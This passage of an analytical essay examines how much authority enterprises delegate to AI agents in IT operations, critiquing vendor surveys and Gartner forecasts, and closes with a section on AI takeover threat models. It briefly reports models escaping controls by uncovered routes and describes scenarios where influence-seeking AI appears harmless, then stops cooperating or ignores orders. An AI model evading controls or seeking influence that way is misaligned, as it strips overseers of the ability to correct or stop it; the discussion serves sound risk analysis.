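Cloud companies treated their conventional automation in much the same way. But Amazon could find the exact fault in its DNS software and fix it, while AI developers are mostly restricting behaviour they can't fully explain. OpenAI accepts that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. It tightened its controls before July and again in August, but after each change a model got out by a route the controls did not cover. The short pauses are therefore weak evidence that the problems were solved.

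After the Hugging Face break-in, several US banks restricted the systems and credentials their own agents could reach and how long the agents could keep working, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. No bank had suffered such an incident, but one source described a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the latest models. All the major banks were still using agents. Malik's complaint is therefore only partly right. A visible failure can lead even uninvolved companies to reduce their agents' authority, but these banks limited their agents rather than removing them.

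Vendors have meanwhile continued to offer more independent agents. On 17 November 2026 Microsoft began rolling out Copilot Autopilot, an agent with its own identity, memory and tools that can ask for human review of important actions. Days earlier, an outage had disrupted Microsoft 365 for about 24 hours, though Microsoft said AI agents had not caused it.

Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* uses that outage to point out a danger in restoring an agent's access. A hospital's AI purchasing agent might order medicine and lose its connection before the confirmation arrives. If the agent repeats the order when it reconnects, the hospital may buy the medicine twice. After the outage, the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online services closed over the weekend and reopened them one by one after checks. A company that cuts off a misbehaving agent halfway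 through a task would likewise need to check the unfinished work before letting the agent continue.

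## Surveys of 2025 and 2026 and the interests of their sponsors

Surveys cover thousands of companies, so they should be a better guide than the few banks that restricted their agents after other companies' incidents to how much authority companies give AI, and to whether the failures of 2025 and 2026 changed their minds. But most of the sponsors sell software or services for IT operations, and their figures depend heavily on what they asked and who answered.

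### One survey, opposite headlines

Riverbed sells software that monitors networks and applications. In October 2026 it published a survey of 1,200 business decision-makers, IT leaders and technical specialists in seven countries. *Australian firms see AI IT gains but still demand oversight* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises the survey. Riverbed had the research firm Coleman Parkes question the same number of people for the previous edition (Riverbed, 2025).

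The main results of 2026 come from very different kinds of answer.

| Result | Kind of answer |
|---|---|
| 90% want AI agents to support autonomous IT operations within two years | Wish |
| 77% say their organisation hesitates to let AI make operational decisions without human approval | Reservation |
| 41% consider their environment fully prepared for AI | Judgement of readiness |
| 21% expect full autonomy within a year | Prediction |
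| 19% of IT operations are automated, on average | Estimate of current practice |
| 9% have fully deployed their AI projects across the organisation | Report of current practice |

The results in this table can support a headline about companies' interest in autonomous IT or one about their hesitation. *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) emphasizes the hesitation. Riverbed's press release, which The Agile Brand Guide published as *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026), leads with the 90% figure. Its headline also changes the answers slightly, replacing "want" with "plan to pursue" for autonomous IT, and "hesitate" to skip human approval with "require" human approval.

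Kobie made a larger mistake in writing that one in five organisations runs automated IT operations. The 19% is the average share of this work that companies have automated. If every company had automated 19% of this work, the average would still be 19%, but no company would have fully automated its IT operations.

If the 90% and the 77% both refer to the whole sample, at least 67% of respondents (90 + 77 − 100) gave both answers, though the two seem contradictory. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* explains the overlap. Only a minority wanted IT that manages itself, while most wanted AI to propose workflows and people to oversee the key decisions. On the five steps described earlier, the majority's preference corresponds to recommending, or acting after approval. Most of the 90% therefore probably want a product that vendors would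 call autonomous but that leaves the decision to an engineer.

### Cisco's 80%

Two weeks earlier, Cisco had published survey results that seemed to show the opposite. The research firm Omdia questioned 1,000 decision-makers in IT and network operations, at organisations with at least 500 employees in North America, western Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, according to ITmedia's *ネットワーク運用、AIにどこまで任せる？*. The figure in the title of Desmond (2026), *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role*, is the share who would give AI a "high or fully autonomous role" in running networks.

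That 80% combines 56% who would do so only if a person approved the AI's actions with 24% who were comfortable with no human oversight. An AI that has to wait for approval is hardly autonomous. So 76% stopped short of letting AI act unsupervised, almost the same as the 77% who hesitated in Riverbed's survey, despite the two surveys' opposite headlines. The match is partly luck, because the questions differ. A company can drop approval and still oversee the results.

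In Cisco's survey, 82% of respondents were comfortable letting AI make some categories of change to the live network by itself. At least 58% must therefore have accepted certain changes without approval while rejecting AI that acts with no oversight in general. This fits what telecom operators and plants have done, and it is probably the survey's most useful result.

Riverbed's figures are harder to reconcile with the 51% of Cisco's respondents who said they already used AI agents in production to take corrective action in real time. A company counts towards that 51% if one agent does one job, whereas Riverbed's 19% is a share of all operations work. ITmedia lists rerouting traffic, adjusting Wi-Fi settings, isolating suspicious devices and resolving whole incidents among the actions that companies hand to agents. SD-WAN equipment and ordinary routers were rerouting traffic long before anyone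 called it agentic.

Each sponsor's results support buying its products. Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026) argued that enterprises had already decided whether to trust AI agents. Cisco reported that the average company in its survey received about 4,100 alerts a day, more than half of them about the network, and estimated that investigating all the network alerts by hand would take about 100 specialists. Cisco sells agents that would do that work. Riverbed reported that 96% of its respondents considered visibility across all their systems important for AI and that 17% had it. Its chief marketing officer then told reporters that Riverbed was helping customers close these gaps. Riverbed therefore benefits from customers' worries about as much as Cisco benefits from their confidence. This matters when judging the 77%, because a result that seems to undercut the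 sponsor is especially credible only if publishing it hurts the sponsor.

### From 15% to 79%

Figures from other surveys varied widely. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reported on a survey that the research firm Vanson Bourne conducted for Avanade, a consultancy, among business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. The monitoring company Dynatrace published *The Pulse of Agentic AI 2026* (2026), and the network equipment maker Extreme Networks published *State of AI for Networking 2026* (2026). SolarWinds, which also sells monitoring software, supplied the figures in Alsop's *Automation will reshape IT operations within three years* (2026). IEEE ComSoc's *IDC Survey of Networking Leaders* presents results from the research firm IDC. Gartner surveyed 360 IT application leaders in 2025.

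| Sponsor | Who answered | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme Networks | 200 technology executives | 79% have deployed AI agents |
| Avanade | 3,600 business decision-makers | 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI, say it can act without routine review |
| IDC | Networking leaders | 46% prefer AI that both decides on network actions and carries them out |
| SolarWinds | 1,040 IT professionals | 35% expect mostly automated IT operations within two to three years |
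| Cisco | 1,000 IT and network decision-makers | 24% are comfortable with AI acting without human oversight |
| Gartner | 360 IT application leaders | 15% are considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents |

The figures differ partly because of who was eligible to answer. Dynatrace surveyed 919 senior leaders "directly involved in or responsible for" developing and implementing AI agents, at companies with revenue of at least $100 million. (Its regional totals add up to 948, so at least one number is probably wrong.) A company that had considered agents and decided against them might have nobody who qualified, so the sample can show how companies with agents supervise them but not how many companies have them. The US Census Bureau is a better source for that, since it surveys firms of every size and has no product to sell. It found that 22% of US firms used AI for any purpose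 in 2026. Most US firms are small, so the share among the large companies surveyed by Cisco and Avanade must be higher, but the Census figure is a reason not to apply "79% of organisations" to business in general.

Definitions explain more of the difference between the surveys' figures. Avanade's respondents reported on five types of AI, including robotic process automation, which is software that repeats fixed sequences of clicks and data entry. 56% said their robotic process automation could act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval. Companies buy this software so that nobody has to approve each step, and some people wouldn't call it AI. The highest figure, 59%, was for chatbots and virtual agents, which mostly answer questions. These figures don't show that companies let AI reconfigure servers. Gartner asked about fully autonomous agents,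 meaning tools that pursue goals without human oversight, and got 15% even though it counted companies that were only considering them.

In SolarWinds' survey, 83% agreed that AI is only as effective as the data it can see, according to APMdigest. That statement is hard to disagree with. SolarWinds presented the figure alongside the 67% whose IT environments were at least moderately fragmented, and it recommended unified visibility, which it sells.

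Surveys also tend to count trials as normal practice. In Extreme Networks' survey, 79% "have deployed" agents, but that could mean one agent that summarises alerts or one that runs every switch in the company. Riverbed's figure for full deployment across an organisation is 9%, which shows how much the result depends on the threshold. Even a company in that 9% might give its AI read-only access, so neither survey directly measures delegated authority.

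Dynatrace reported that people verify 69% of the decisions AI agents make, and that 13% of respondents rely only on fully autonomous agents. The 69% figure doesn't distinguish approval before an action from review afterwards. For IT and customer support, respondents expected work to be split evenly in the long term between work with a person in the loop and work without one. That expectation is notable because the respondents are leaders in charge of AI agents, who have every reason to be optimistic.

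### Managers answering for engineers

The person who signs the contract may know little about how the software runs. In Riverbed's 2025 survey, 42% of business leaders said their organisation was fully prepared to implement AI projects, compared with 25% of technical specialists. A sample split equally between the two groups would give 33.5%, and one with four leaders for every specialist would give 38.6%. Riverbed could therefore move its headline figure by about five points by changing the mix of respondents, even if neither group's answers changed.

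The gap persisted in 2026. Lagonsin reported that 42% of all respondents, but only 36% of the specialists, were highly confident in how their organisation governed AI. Specialists also favoured supervision more than leaders did and were less likely to expect autonomous IT to become their company's normal way of working. Specialists aren't neutral, since some may be worried about their jobs. But they are better placed to know whether the data is clean and which systems the agents can reach, so their answers on those questions deserve more weight.

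Avanade's figures come entirely from managers describing their own teams. Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, 25% reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions, and 37% of respondents said AI had confused who owned a decision. In Riverbed's survey, 51% said they lacked enough oversight of how their AI agents performed. Companies without that oversight are partly guessing when they estimate how often their agents act alone. Their estimates may be too low if an agent holds permissions that nobody remembers granting, as in several of the failures described earlier, or too high if a manager believes a product acts by itself because it was sold as autonomous.

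### Intentions and what gets published

In Cisco's survey, 84% of respondents expected a fully AI-led operating model within twelve months. Riverbed asked a similar question in the same season, and 21% expected full autonomy within a year. The vagueness of "AI-led" probably explains much of the difference. The 84% is also very doubtful because the IT leaders Cisco surveyed in 2019 were far too optimistic about intent-based networks. Gartner's predictions about agents need separate treatment because Gartner makes them as an analyst rather than by surveying its clients' hopes.

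The 46% in IDC's survey expressed a preference, which is even weaker evidence. Respondents could choose between AI that decides and acts, a guided approach (41%) and no AI involvement (13%). Someone who would like an AI to fix the network overnight, if it worked, could honestly choose AI that decides and acts but never turn on such a feature.

Outsiders can't see the surveys these companies didn't publish or the questions they left out, so selective publication is hard to prove. The presentation of published results is easier to check. Cisco released three findings from its study ahead of the full report, and all three supported its argument. Riverbed reported that only 21% rated their data quality as excellent. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence et al., 2026) reported that over 90% of data-centre operators were very or mostly confident in the data from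 their sensors and equipment. The two samples were judging different data, but Riverbed also published the share who chose the best answer, while Uptime added the two best answers together. Only 35% to 45% of Uptime's respondents, depending on the aspect of the data, were "very confident", and reporting that share alone would have made the result look like a problem that a product could solve.

Sponsors don't necessarily invent results, and the surveys contain plenty that are awkward for them. Cisco, for example, chose to publish that 56% wanted human approval. But readers have to look past the headlines to find such results. The safest results to use are those that hold up across sponsors who wanted different answers. One is that roughly three-quarters of managers at large organisations don't want AI to act without human approval or oversight.

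### Did trust fall in 2026?

A single survey can't show whether opinion moved, but two organisations have repeated their questions.

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, has less of a stake in the results than most sponsors because it doesn't depend on selling AI for operations. Its survey asks operators for which tasks they "would allow AI to make operational decisions in a data center", assuming adequate training on historical data. The survey had 630 respondents in 2025 and 613 in 2026.

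| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Configuration changes to equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

Donnellan and colleagues write that trust declined across most uses. In their own figures it fell for three of the six tasks, rose for two and stayed the same for one. Some of these movements could also be chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two years and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of respondents, random samples would differ by chance by up to about

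1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

in 19 cases out of 20. For setpoints this is 5.2 percentage points, so a fall of four points may mean nothing. For configuration changes it is about 4 points, and the rise was two. Uptime's respondents volunteered, which adds uncertainty that the formula leaves out.

The 11-point fall in the share who expect AI to reduce human error is well outside the margin of error. Operators have lowered their expectations of AI, while the share who would let it change equipment has barely moved. The current level of trust may matter more than the trend. About two-thirds would not let AI choose setpoints within predefined ranges, which Google has let its cooling system do since 2018. They may have good reasons, since few of them have Google's engineers. Their answers are also hypothetical, and Donnellan and colleagues note that few organisations have experience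 with AI built for data centres. They expect the results to change a lot as operators gain some.

They suggest that repeated reports of AI errors in companies probably explain the new caution. That is plausible but is their interpretation. The survey ran in April and May 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer's break-ins, so those disclosures can't have contributed.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed its readers in July and August. In July, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already let certain changes go live based on automated tests, without human review, or were building systems to allow this within a year. In August, 56% said so. Plumb (2026) reported the drop in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, along with details that make it hard to interpret.

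The August figure of 56% combines the 32% who already allowed such changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% who were working towards it. These percentages leave out the 16% of the 140 respondents who had no autonomous agents, so the 32% is about 38 people. The 56% would fall if companies shelved their plans, even if none withdrew authority from an agent. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%, and that share also reflects plans.

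Plumb considered whether a different mix of respondents could explain the fall. People with the final say on AI purchases rose from 44% of the July sample to 53% of the August one. This should have raised the August figure, because in both months these buyers were more willing than other respondents to drop human review. Among them, the share willing to do so fell from 88% to 61%. Plumb concluded that a meaningful shift had occurred within the surveyed organisations.

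But the two surveys drew on separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part, so they may have covered few of the same organisations. A stronger reason for doubt is that the share using OpenAI's tools for testing AI systems rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt a product that fast, so the August sample probably contained many more OpenAI customers than the July one. Samples that use such different tools could easily differ in how much they trust agents. Statistical tests don't help here, because they account for chance differences between random samples, and these respondents selected themselves.

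A real loss of confidence is probably still part of the explanation. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in late July, and 61% of the August respondents who tested their AI before release had seen an agent or AI feature pass those tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. Plumb notes that an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for slower AI development can't have been the cause, since he published it in September, and that the data don't establish any other cause. VentureBeat could learn much more by asking the same companies the same questions each month, and by asking those that had taken permissions away from an agent why they did so.

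## Forecasts for 2027 to 2030 and how far to believe them

Most managers surveyed in 2026 wanted people to keep control over what AI does, but Gartner expects companies to drop much of that control within a few years. In November 2025 it forecast that by 2029, 70% of enterprises would "deploy agentic AI as a part of IT infrastructure operations", up from under 5% that year. The sentence appears in Kubermatic's *The Future of I&O 2030* (2025), a page on which a software vendor offers the Gartner report. (I&O stands for infrastructure and operations, and agentic AI means AI agents and the software that coordinates them.)

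Gartner repeated the forecast in December and added others. According to Itential's *Gartner Predicts 2026*, another vendor's page, Gartner expects the share of IT operations workflows with a human in the loop to fall from 95% in 2025 to 40% by 2028. It also expects AI agents to reshape half of all infrastructure and operations departments by 2030. In October 2026, Gartner forecast that half of organisations would use AI agents "with minimal human involvement in IT operations" by 2030, up from "nearly 0%" in 2026, according to IT-Online's *Top AI trends in infrastructure and operations in 2027* (2026). Jonathan Forest, a Gartner analyst who also worked on the December forecasts, described this as a shift to "human-on-the-loop" operations, in which people review only the exceptions.

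Mreža's *AI će preuzeti četvrtinu poslova u IT infrastrukturi i operacijama*, a Croatian article on Gartner's 2026 Hype Cycle for AI in IT operations, forecasts adoption by 60% of enterprises by 2029, up from under 10% in 2026. It also forecasts that people will approve 20% of the actions AI proposes by 2029, down from 80% in 2025.

Gartner (2026) also forecast in May that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would "demote or decommission autonomous AI agents" after incidents in live use exposed gaps in governance. According to IT-Online's *Weak AI governance will lead to business-critical service disruptions* (2026), Gartner forecast in November that, without strong governance, 40% of the operations departments that scale up AI would suffer a business-critical disruption by 2028. Gartner's *The Infrastructure Enterprises Need to Support Agentic AI at Scale* says that by 2029 at least 70% of organisations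 with agents in live operations will have a "material service, security or cost incident linked in part to insufficient runtime controls". Runtime controls are checks that work while the agent is running.

The most alarming forecast is Gartner's warning that wrongly configured AI could shut down the critical infrastructure of a G20 country by 2028, according to *Analysten warnen vor Blackout durch fehlerhafte KI-Systeme*, a Reuters report on cash.ch. For example, a power grid's forecasting model might mistake an ordinary rise in demand for instability and cut off whole regions. The cause could be a faulty update that an engineer installed in good faith. As reported, the forecast says only that this "could" happen, so it would be hard to prove wrong even if no such shutdown occurs by 2028.

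### Other analysts and the suppliers

IDC (2025) similarly forecast that by 2030 AI agents would handle hundreds of operational processes at once and pass difficult issues to people. In December 2025 IDC projected more than a billion active agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025, but the total includes agents built into ordinary applications, so it is a poor measure of their authority over infrastructure. In slides from April 2026, IDC advised companies to "move from human in the loop to human on the loop", while 47% of enterprises were still evaluating or piloting agents (IDC, 2026).

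Where suppliers are heading is easier to judge from the products they sell. Amazon and Microsoft already sell agents that can change live systems, and Microsoft's can do so without approval. Itential says that Lumen, a telecom company that uses its software, is "on a path to 80% machine-to-machine operations", but gives no date. Telefónica has made a clearer commitment with its level 4 target for 2030.

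### How Gartner makes its forecasts and vendors use them

Gartner calls these statements strategic planning assumptions. Each one gives a percentage and a year but no range or probability, so readers can't tell whether Gartner considers 70% nearly certain or the middle of a wide range. Gartner says its research draws on surveys, conversations with clients and more than 23,000 vendor briefings, but vendors brief analysts about what they hope to sell.

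Analysts also choose which forecasts to publish. *AI Predicts 2026* (Chandrasekaran, Kandaswamy and colleagues, 2025), part of a related Gartner series, describes its selection as "our boldest and most impactful predictions". Forecasts chosen for boldness will include more dramatic numbers than a fair sample of what the analysts believe.

Vendors then use the reports to find customers. Itential, which sells software that controls what agents may do, cites the 70% figure on its page and argues that the hard part is trusting an agent to change live infrastructure. Gartner's warnings are as useful to such a vendor as its optimism, because they create demand for controls on the agents that the optimism helps sell. According to the small print on the same page, Gartner's research consists of "opinions" and should not be construed as statements of fact.

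The forecasts may still be right, and they may even help to bring about what they predict. Forest warned that heads of operations who don't reorganise around agents risk "irrelevance", and hearing that from Gartner may lead some managers to buy agents.

### What "deploy" covers

Others have retold Gartner's 70% forecast in stronger terms. Gartner wrote that enterprises would deploy agents "as a part of" operations. PagerDuty's *Predicts 2026* says they will deploy agents "to simultaneously operate their IT infrastructure", and *Why the future of IT operations is autonomous*, a guest column in DQ Channels, says they will "run agentic AI systems" to operate it. Gartner's own explanation is weaker than either. In a March 2026 article, translated in @IT's *エージェント型AIでITインフラ運用は転換期に 担当部署の役割は大きく変化*, enterprises adopt agents with the aim of semi-autonomous operation, and agents carry out routine tasks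 within limits that staff have set.

A company could count as having deployed agents after very little effort. One of Itential's telecom customers put five agents into production in four days. Other companies will receive agents in products they already own. FinTech BizNews' *AI Agents Will Be Applied In 60% Of All IT Operations Tools* (2026) reports that Gartner expects vendors to build agents into 60% of all IT operations tools by 2028. If a company uses five IT operations tools, and each has an independent 60% chance of including an agent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. Somebody still has to switch the agent on, and even then it might only read logs.

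Some of these products may not be agents. Most products on the market are assistants, and vendors sometimes relabel an assistant as an agent, according to *Hype Cycle for AI in ITSM, 2026* (Matchett, Laske and Shetty, 2026), a Gartner report on IT service management (the handling of staff requests and IT faults through tickets).

Gartner (2026) distinguished AI products by delegated authority in April, when it forecast that by 2028 over half of enterprises would stop paying for AI that only assists and would favour platforms that commit to results. This is a much bolder claim than the 70% forecast, because it requires companies to abandon advisory tools that many of them like.

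### Whether the forecasts fit together

The forecasts measure different things, which makes some of the tension between them hard to see. Gartner expects 60% of IT operations workflows to have no human in the loop by 2028, but only half of organisations to use agents with minimal human involvement by 2030. If all organisations had the same number of workflows, and the half using such agents removed human approval from every workflow, only 50% of workflows would run without approval, even in 2030. The two forecasts could still be compatible if the 60% includes conventional scripts, counts only workflows that already use agents, or includes workflows where people no longer approve actions but stay heavily involved in other ways.

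The forecast about demoting agents has a similar problem. If almost no organisation used agents with minimal human involvement in 2026, 40% of all enterprises could hardly withdraw authority from such agents by 2027. The forecast makes more sense if it covers agents throughout a business, such as those that answer customers, or if the 40% refers only to enterprises that have autonomous agents.

Two forecasts for 2030 could both be right, because the share of workflows that are automated can differ from the share of work. Matchett and colleagues expect AI and automation to enable 80% of core service-management workflows to run autonomously, with people handling only exceptions. In a survey described in ITPro's *Gartner says 'AI will touch all IT work' by 2030*, chief information officers expect AI alone to do about 25% of IT work. Suppose an IT department gets 100 tickets, of which 80 are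 simple requests such as password resets that take five minutes each, and 20 are harder problems that take an hour each. Automating all the simple requests would remove 80% of the tickets but only 400 of 1,600 minutes, or 25% of the work.

Matchett and colleagues also forecast that agents' actions will cause at least 2,000 incidents in each medium-sized organisation in 2028. Even if one action in 20 caused an incident, an organisation's agents would have to take 40,000 actions that year, or about 110 a day. The forecast therefore depends on companies delegating a great deal very soon, although the same report describes agents in this field as "largely aspirational".

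Gartner's warning about material incidents could come true much more easily. In a Gartner survey of 298 operations leaders in June and July 2026, 95% said their organisation had had at least one agent-related incident in the past year, according to IT-Online. If Gartner's other figure is right, almost none of these organisations can have been using agents with minimal human involvement, so agents evidently cause incidents at lower levels of authority too. A surprisingly large bill would also count as a material cost incident.

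### How fast companies would have to move

Forecasts with different starting points are hard to compare by eye. A rise from 5% to 10% doubles a technology's share, but a share of 60% can't double. Odds avoid this problem. If a share is p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and when a technology spreads along a regular S-shaped curve, its odds grow by the same factor every year. If the share goes from p₁ to p₂ in t years, the yearly factor is

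g = [ (p₂/(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁/(1 − p₁)) ]^(1/t)

For the 70% forecast to come true, the odds must rise from 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, to 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. They must multiply by about 44 over four years, or about 2.6 each year.

The table applies the same calculation to the other forecasts and to some comparisons, including Gartner's earlier forecast for network automation (APMdigest) and AI use among US firms. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that AI use among these firms rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question.

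| Measure | Change | Period | Odds multiply each year by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations using agents with minimal human involvement (forecast) | 1% (assumed) to 50% | 2026 to 2030 | 3.2 |
| Workflows without a human in the loop (forecast) | 5% to 60% | 2025 to 2028 | 3.1 |
| Enterprises with agents in infrastructure operations (forecast) | 5% to 70% | 2025 to 2029 | 2.6 |
| The same, as revised in 2026 (forecast) | 10% to 60% | 2026 to 2029 | 2.4 |
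| AI-proposed actions taken without approval (forecast) | 20% to 80% | 2025 to 2029 | 2.0 |
| SD-WAN (rough estimate) | 2% to 50% | 2017 to 2023 | 1.9 |
| Enterprises that automate over half of their network work (forecast) | 10% to 30% | 2023 to 2026 | 1.6 |
| US firms using AI (measured) | 18% to 22% | Eight months | 1.5 |
| Telecom operators rating themselves at level 3 or above (survey) | 19% to 21% | One year | 1.1 |

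Several of the forecasts start from "under" 5% or 10%, so their true growth factors are higher than those listed. The SD-WAN row mixes two measures, because the early figure is based on projects and the later one on market share.

Even so, the forecasts for agents require adoption at least as fast as that of SD-WAN, the most successful networking technology of the last decade, and most require it to be much faster. If agents spread through infrastructure operations from 5% of enterprises in 2025, they would reach about 40% in 2029 at SD-WAN's pace, or about 20% at the pace of AI use among US firms. The slowest row is also the closest measure of delegated authority, although its figures are operators' self-assessments.

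Agents in other parts of the business seem to have spread faster than this. IDC reported in December 2025 that 40% of US enterprises had put agents into production. Gartner (2025) forecast that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5% in August 2025, which would multiply the odds by more than six per year. Vendors can add agents by updating their products, but customers are slower to decide how much those agents may change.

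### Why this time could be different

Comparisons with earlier technologies may be misleading, because an AI agent can attempt repairs that nobody has scripted, even in the untidy networks where intent-based networking failed. Gartner argues that agents will also be easier to adopt because staff can direct them in ordinary language, while older automation needed scarce and expensive programming skills, as @IT explains.

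Agents have also been improving while companies decide what to do with them. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI models complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and Anthropic later put the doubling time at roughly four months. At the slower rate, the length would double 12 more times in four years, an increase of about 4,000 times. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but SD-WAN did not improve at anything like this rate while companies were deciding whether to adopt it.

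Managers have financial reasons to hurry. According to ZeroUno's *Il ruolo dell'AI nell'IT Operation*, 52% of chief information officers named cutting costs as their top priority for 2026, and most expected AI to help. Gartner analysts also warned them to expect much higher prices for traditional cloud services as the big cloud companies try to recover their AI spending, according to Computer Weekly's *Brace for cloud price hikes and AI failures amid pressure to modernise*.

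Moving an agent up a step in authority doesn't take years once a company has the right data. Malik's team at Microsoft took five months to go from an agent that gave accurate advice to one that acted without approval. A company that started in 2028 would have plenty of time to do the same before 2030, though few companies have Microsoft's engineers or as many incidents to learn from.

### Reliability, responsibility and cost

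A model that completes a day-long task half the time is very useful to a programmer, who can test the result and discard it if it's wrong, but dangerous in charge of a live database. An agent that made 50 repairs a day and got 99% of them right would still make a bad repair every other day on average. Success at longer tasks shows that agents are becoming more capable, but operations departments need to know how often agents fail at short tasks and what happens when they do.

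Many projects haven't reached that stage. In a Gartner survey of 782 operations leaders in late 2025, 28% of AI uses in infrastructure and operations fully succeeded and met expectations for financial return, while 20% failed outright (Gartner, 2026). Newer models may do better, but some causes of failure lie outside the model. In *Why most agentic AI strategies fail in I&O*, Mukhyala blames unstable interfaces, missing information about how systems connect, and permissions that are too broad. He is one of the analysts behind the December forecasts, so he is not opposed to the idea.

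He may be too pessimistic about interfaces. He writes that agents can't infer that a command has changed, but an agent that gets an error message can often look up the new syntax, which a script can't do. The missing information is a harder problem, and it also held back automatic repair in AIOps. Vendors now sell AI to keep a company's map of its equipment up to date, but according to Matchett and colleagues' report, under 1% of the target market uses it, and there is limited evidence that it consistently makes the maps more accurate.

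Gartner points out that an organisation remains accountable for what its autonomous agents do, and elsewhere advises companies to negotiate the limits of liability with their vendors. A manager who lets agents act without approval therefore accepts the risk of mistakes by software she didn't write and can't fully inspect. There was little evidence that liability held back AIOps, and there is no better evidence that it is holding back agents, but it gives managers a reason to start with repairs that can't do much harm.

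Cost also works against agents. Providers charge for language models by the token, a fragment of text, and an agent uses many tokens reading logs and checking its own plans. IT-Online reported that Gartner expects enterprises with uncapped token pricing to exceed their initial cost expectations by more than 50% through 2027, compared with those on predictable pricing. A script that restarts a server costs almost nothing to run. Agents are therefore most valuable on unfamiliar faults, where no script exists, but there they have no record to justify letting them act alone. They could earn trust quickly on familiar faults, but a script is often cheaper for those. In the Infosys and HFS Research study cited by DQ Channels, 60% of large enterprises said their most advanced agents still performed simple, rules-based tasks.

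Falling prices could weaken this objection by 2030. Agents can also write the scripts. A company would then get cheap, predictable repairs, and a person would approve each script once instead of approving every repair.

### Which forecasts are plausible

The forecasts become easier to judge when matched to the five steps of authority.

| Step | Forecast | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Observe or recommend | 60% to 70% of enterprises have agents in infrastructure operations by 2029 | Plausible, and likely if one read-only agent counts |
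| Act after approval | None of these forecasts isolates it | Could plausibly become normal for routine changes by 2029, since Amazon and Microsoft already sell it |
| Act, with review by exception | Half of organisations use agents with minimal human involvement by 2030 | Plausible for a few kinds of low-risk repair, unlikely for most operations work |
| Act, with review by exception | Only 40% of workflows have a human in the loop by 2028 | Unlikely for all IT operations, possible among workflows that already use agents |
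| Act, with review by exception | 80% of core service-management workflows can run autonomously by 2030 | Plausible as a share of tickets, doubtful as a share of working time |
| Act alone | 15% of agents are fully autonomous within seven years | Unlikely for agents that can change important systems |

The figure in the last row comes from two Gartner analysts, who presented it at a conference as a caution against expecting too much, ZeroUno reported. It is still a large share if "fully autonomous" means that no one plans to check the agent's work. Gartner advises operations departments that high-impact actions will still need a person's sign-off. Only 15% of the leaders it surveyed in mid-2026 had automatic circuit breakers to stop a runaway agent.

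Half of organisations could reach review by exception by 2030 without much change in managers' attitudes, since 82% of respondents to Cisco's survey were already comfortable letting AI make some kinds of live change by itself. The organisations would need working products, a limited list of permitted repairs and enough successful repairs to justify no longer approving each one. The 2028 forecast allows much less time and covers most workflows, including network changes and upgrades, which telecom operators have automated least despite having far more practice.

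The warnings are more credible for early adopters than for enterprises in general. Some companies that give agents broad permissions will probably have a serious incident and cut those permissions back, as several did in 2025 and 2026. Few are likely to remove the agents for good. Gartner analyst Nathan Hill said operations leaders have less freedom to switch agents off as they come to depend on them, according to IT-Online.

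## What AI takeover scenarios assume an AI controls

The forecasts for 2030 concern agents that restart servers, reroute traffic and close tickets. An AI takeover scenario describes how AI systems could gain power that people cannot take back. Researchers write these scenarios as stories or chains of argument, usually to show how a "misaligned" system, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, could gain such power. Few scenarios mention IT operations, but each needs some way for software to gain control of something important. This can happen in three ways: society gradually hands over authority, an AI abuses the authority it holds inside the company that built it, or an AI breaks into systems it has no permission to use.

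### Authority that society hands over

In Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), companies, police forces, government agencies and armies automate their work because software does better on whatever they measure. Software told to reduce complaints about the police, for example, might do so by suppressing them. Without anyone seizing control, human judgement gradually loses its ability to compete with systems that improve by trial and error.

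Christiano then adds systems that have learned to seek influence. They first gain it by being useful and looking harmless. They change their behaviour once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. He expects such a failure to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, the disturbance pushes others outside the conditions they were trained for, and the influence-seeking ones stop cooperating because they now have more to gain from the aftermath than from cooperating. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and the automated institution ignores it.

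Operations matter a great deal in sudden takeover scenarios, because people can't recover if software runs the networks and power supplies and nobody can run them by hand. When Amazon's DNS automation failed in 2025, its engineers could still restore the records themselves. The fading skills that Bainbridge worried about would therefore also make it harder to recover from a takeover.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that incremental AI progress could erode human influence over the main systems of society, even without a sudden leap in capability or an AI that is openly hostile or seeks influence. Control of IT operations matters little in this scenario, because engineers could go on approving every router change while AI did most of the paid work and wrote most of the advice that governments followed.

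### Authority inside an AI company

Christiano thought that if AI progressed very fast, the same problems would occur inside an AI laboratory before the technology had spread. Several later scenarios start inside a laboratory.

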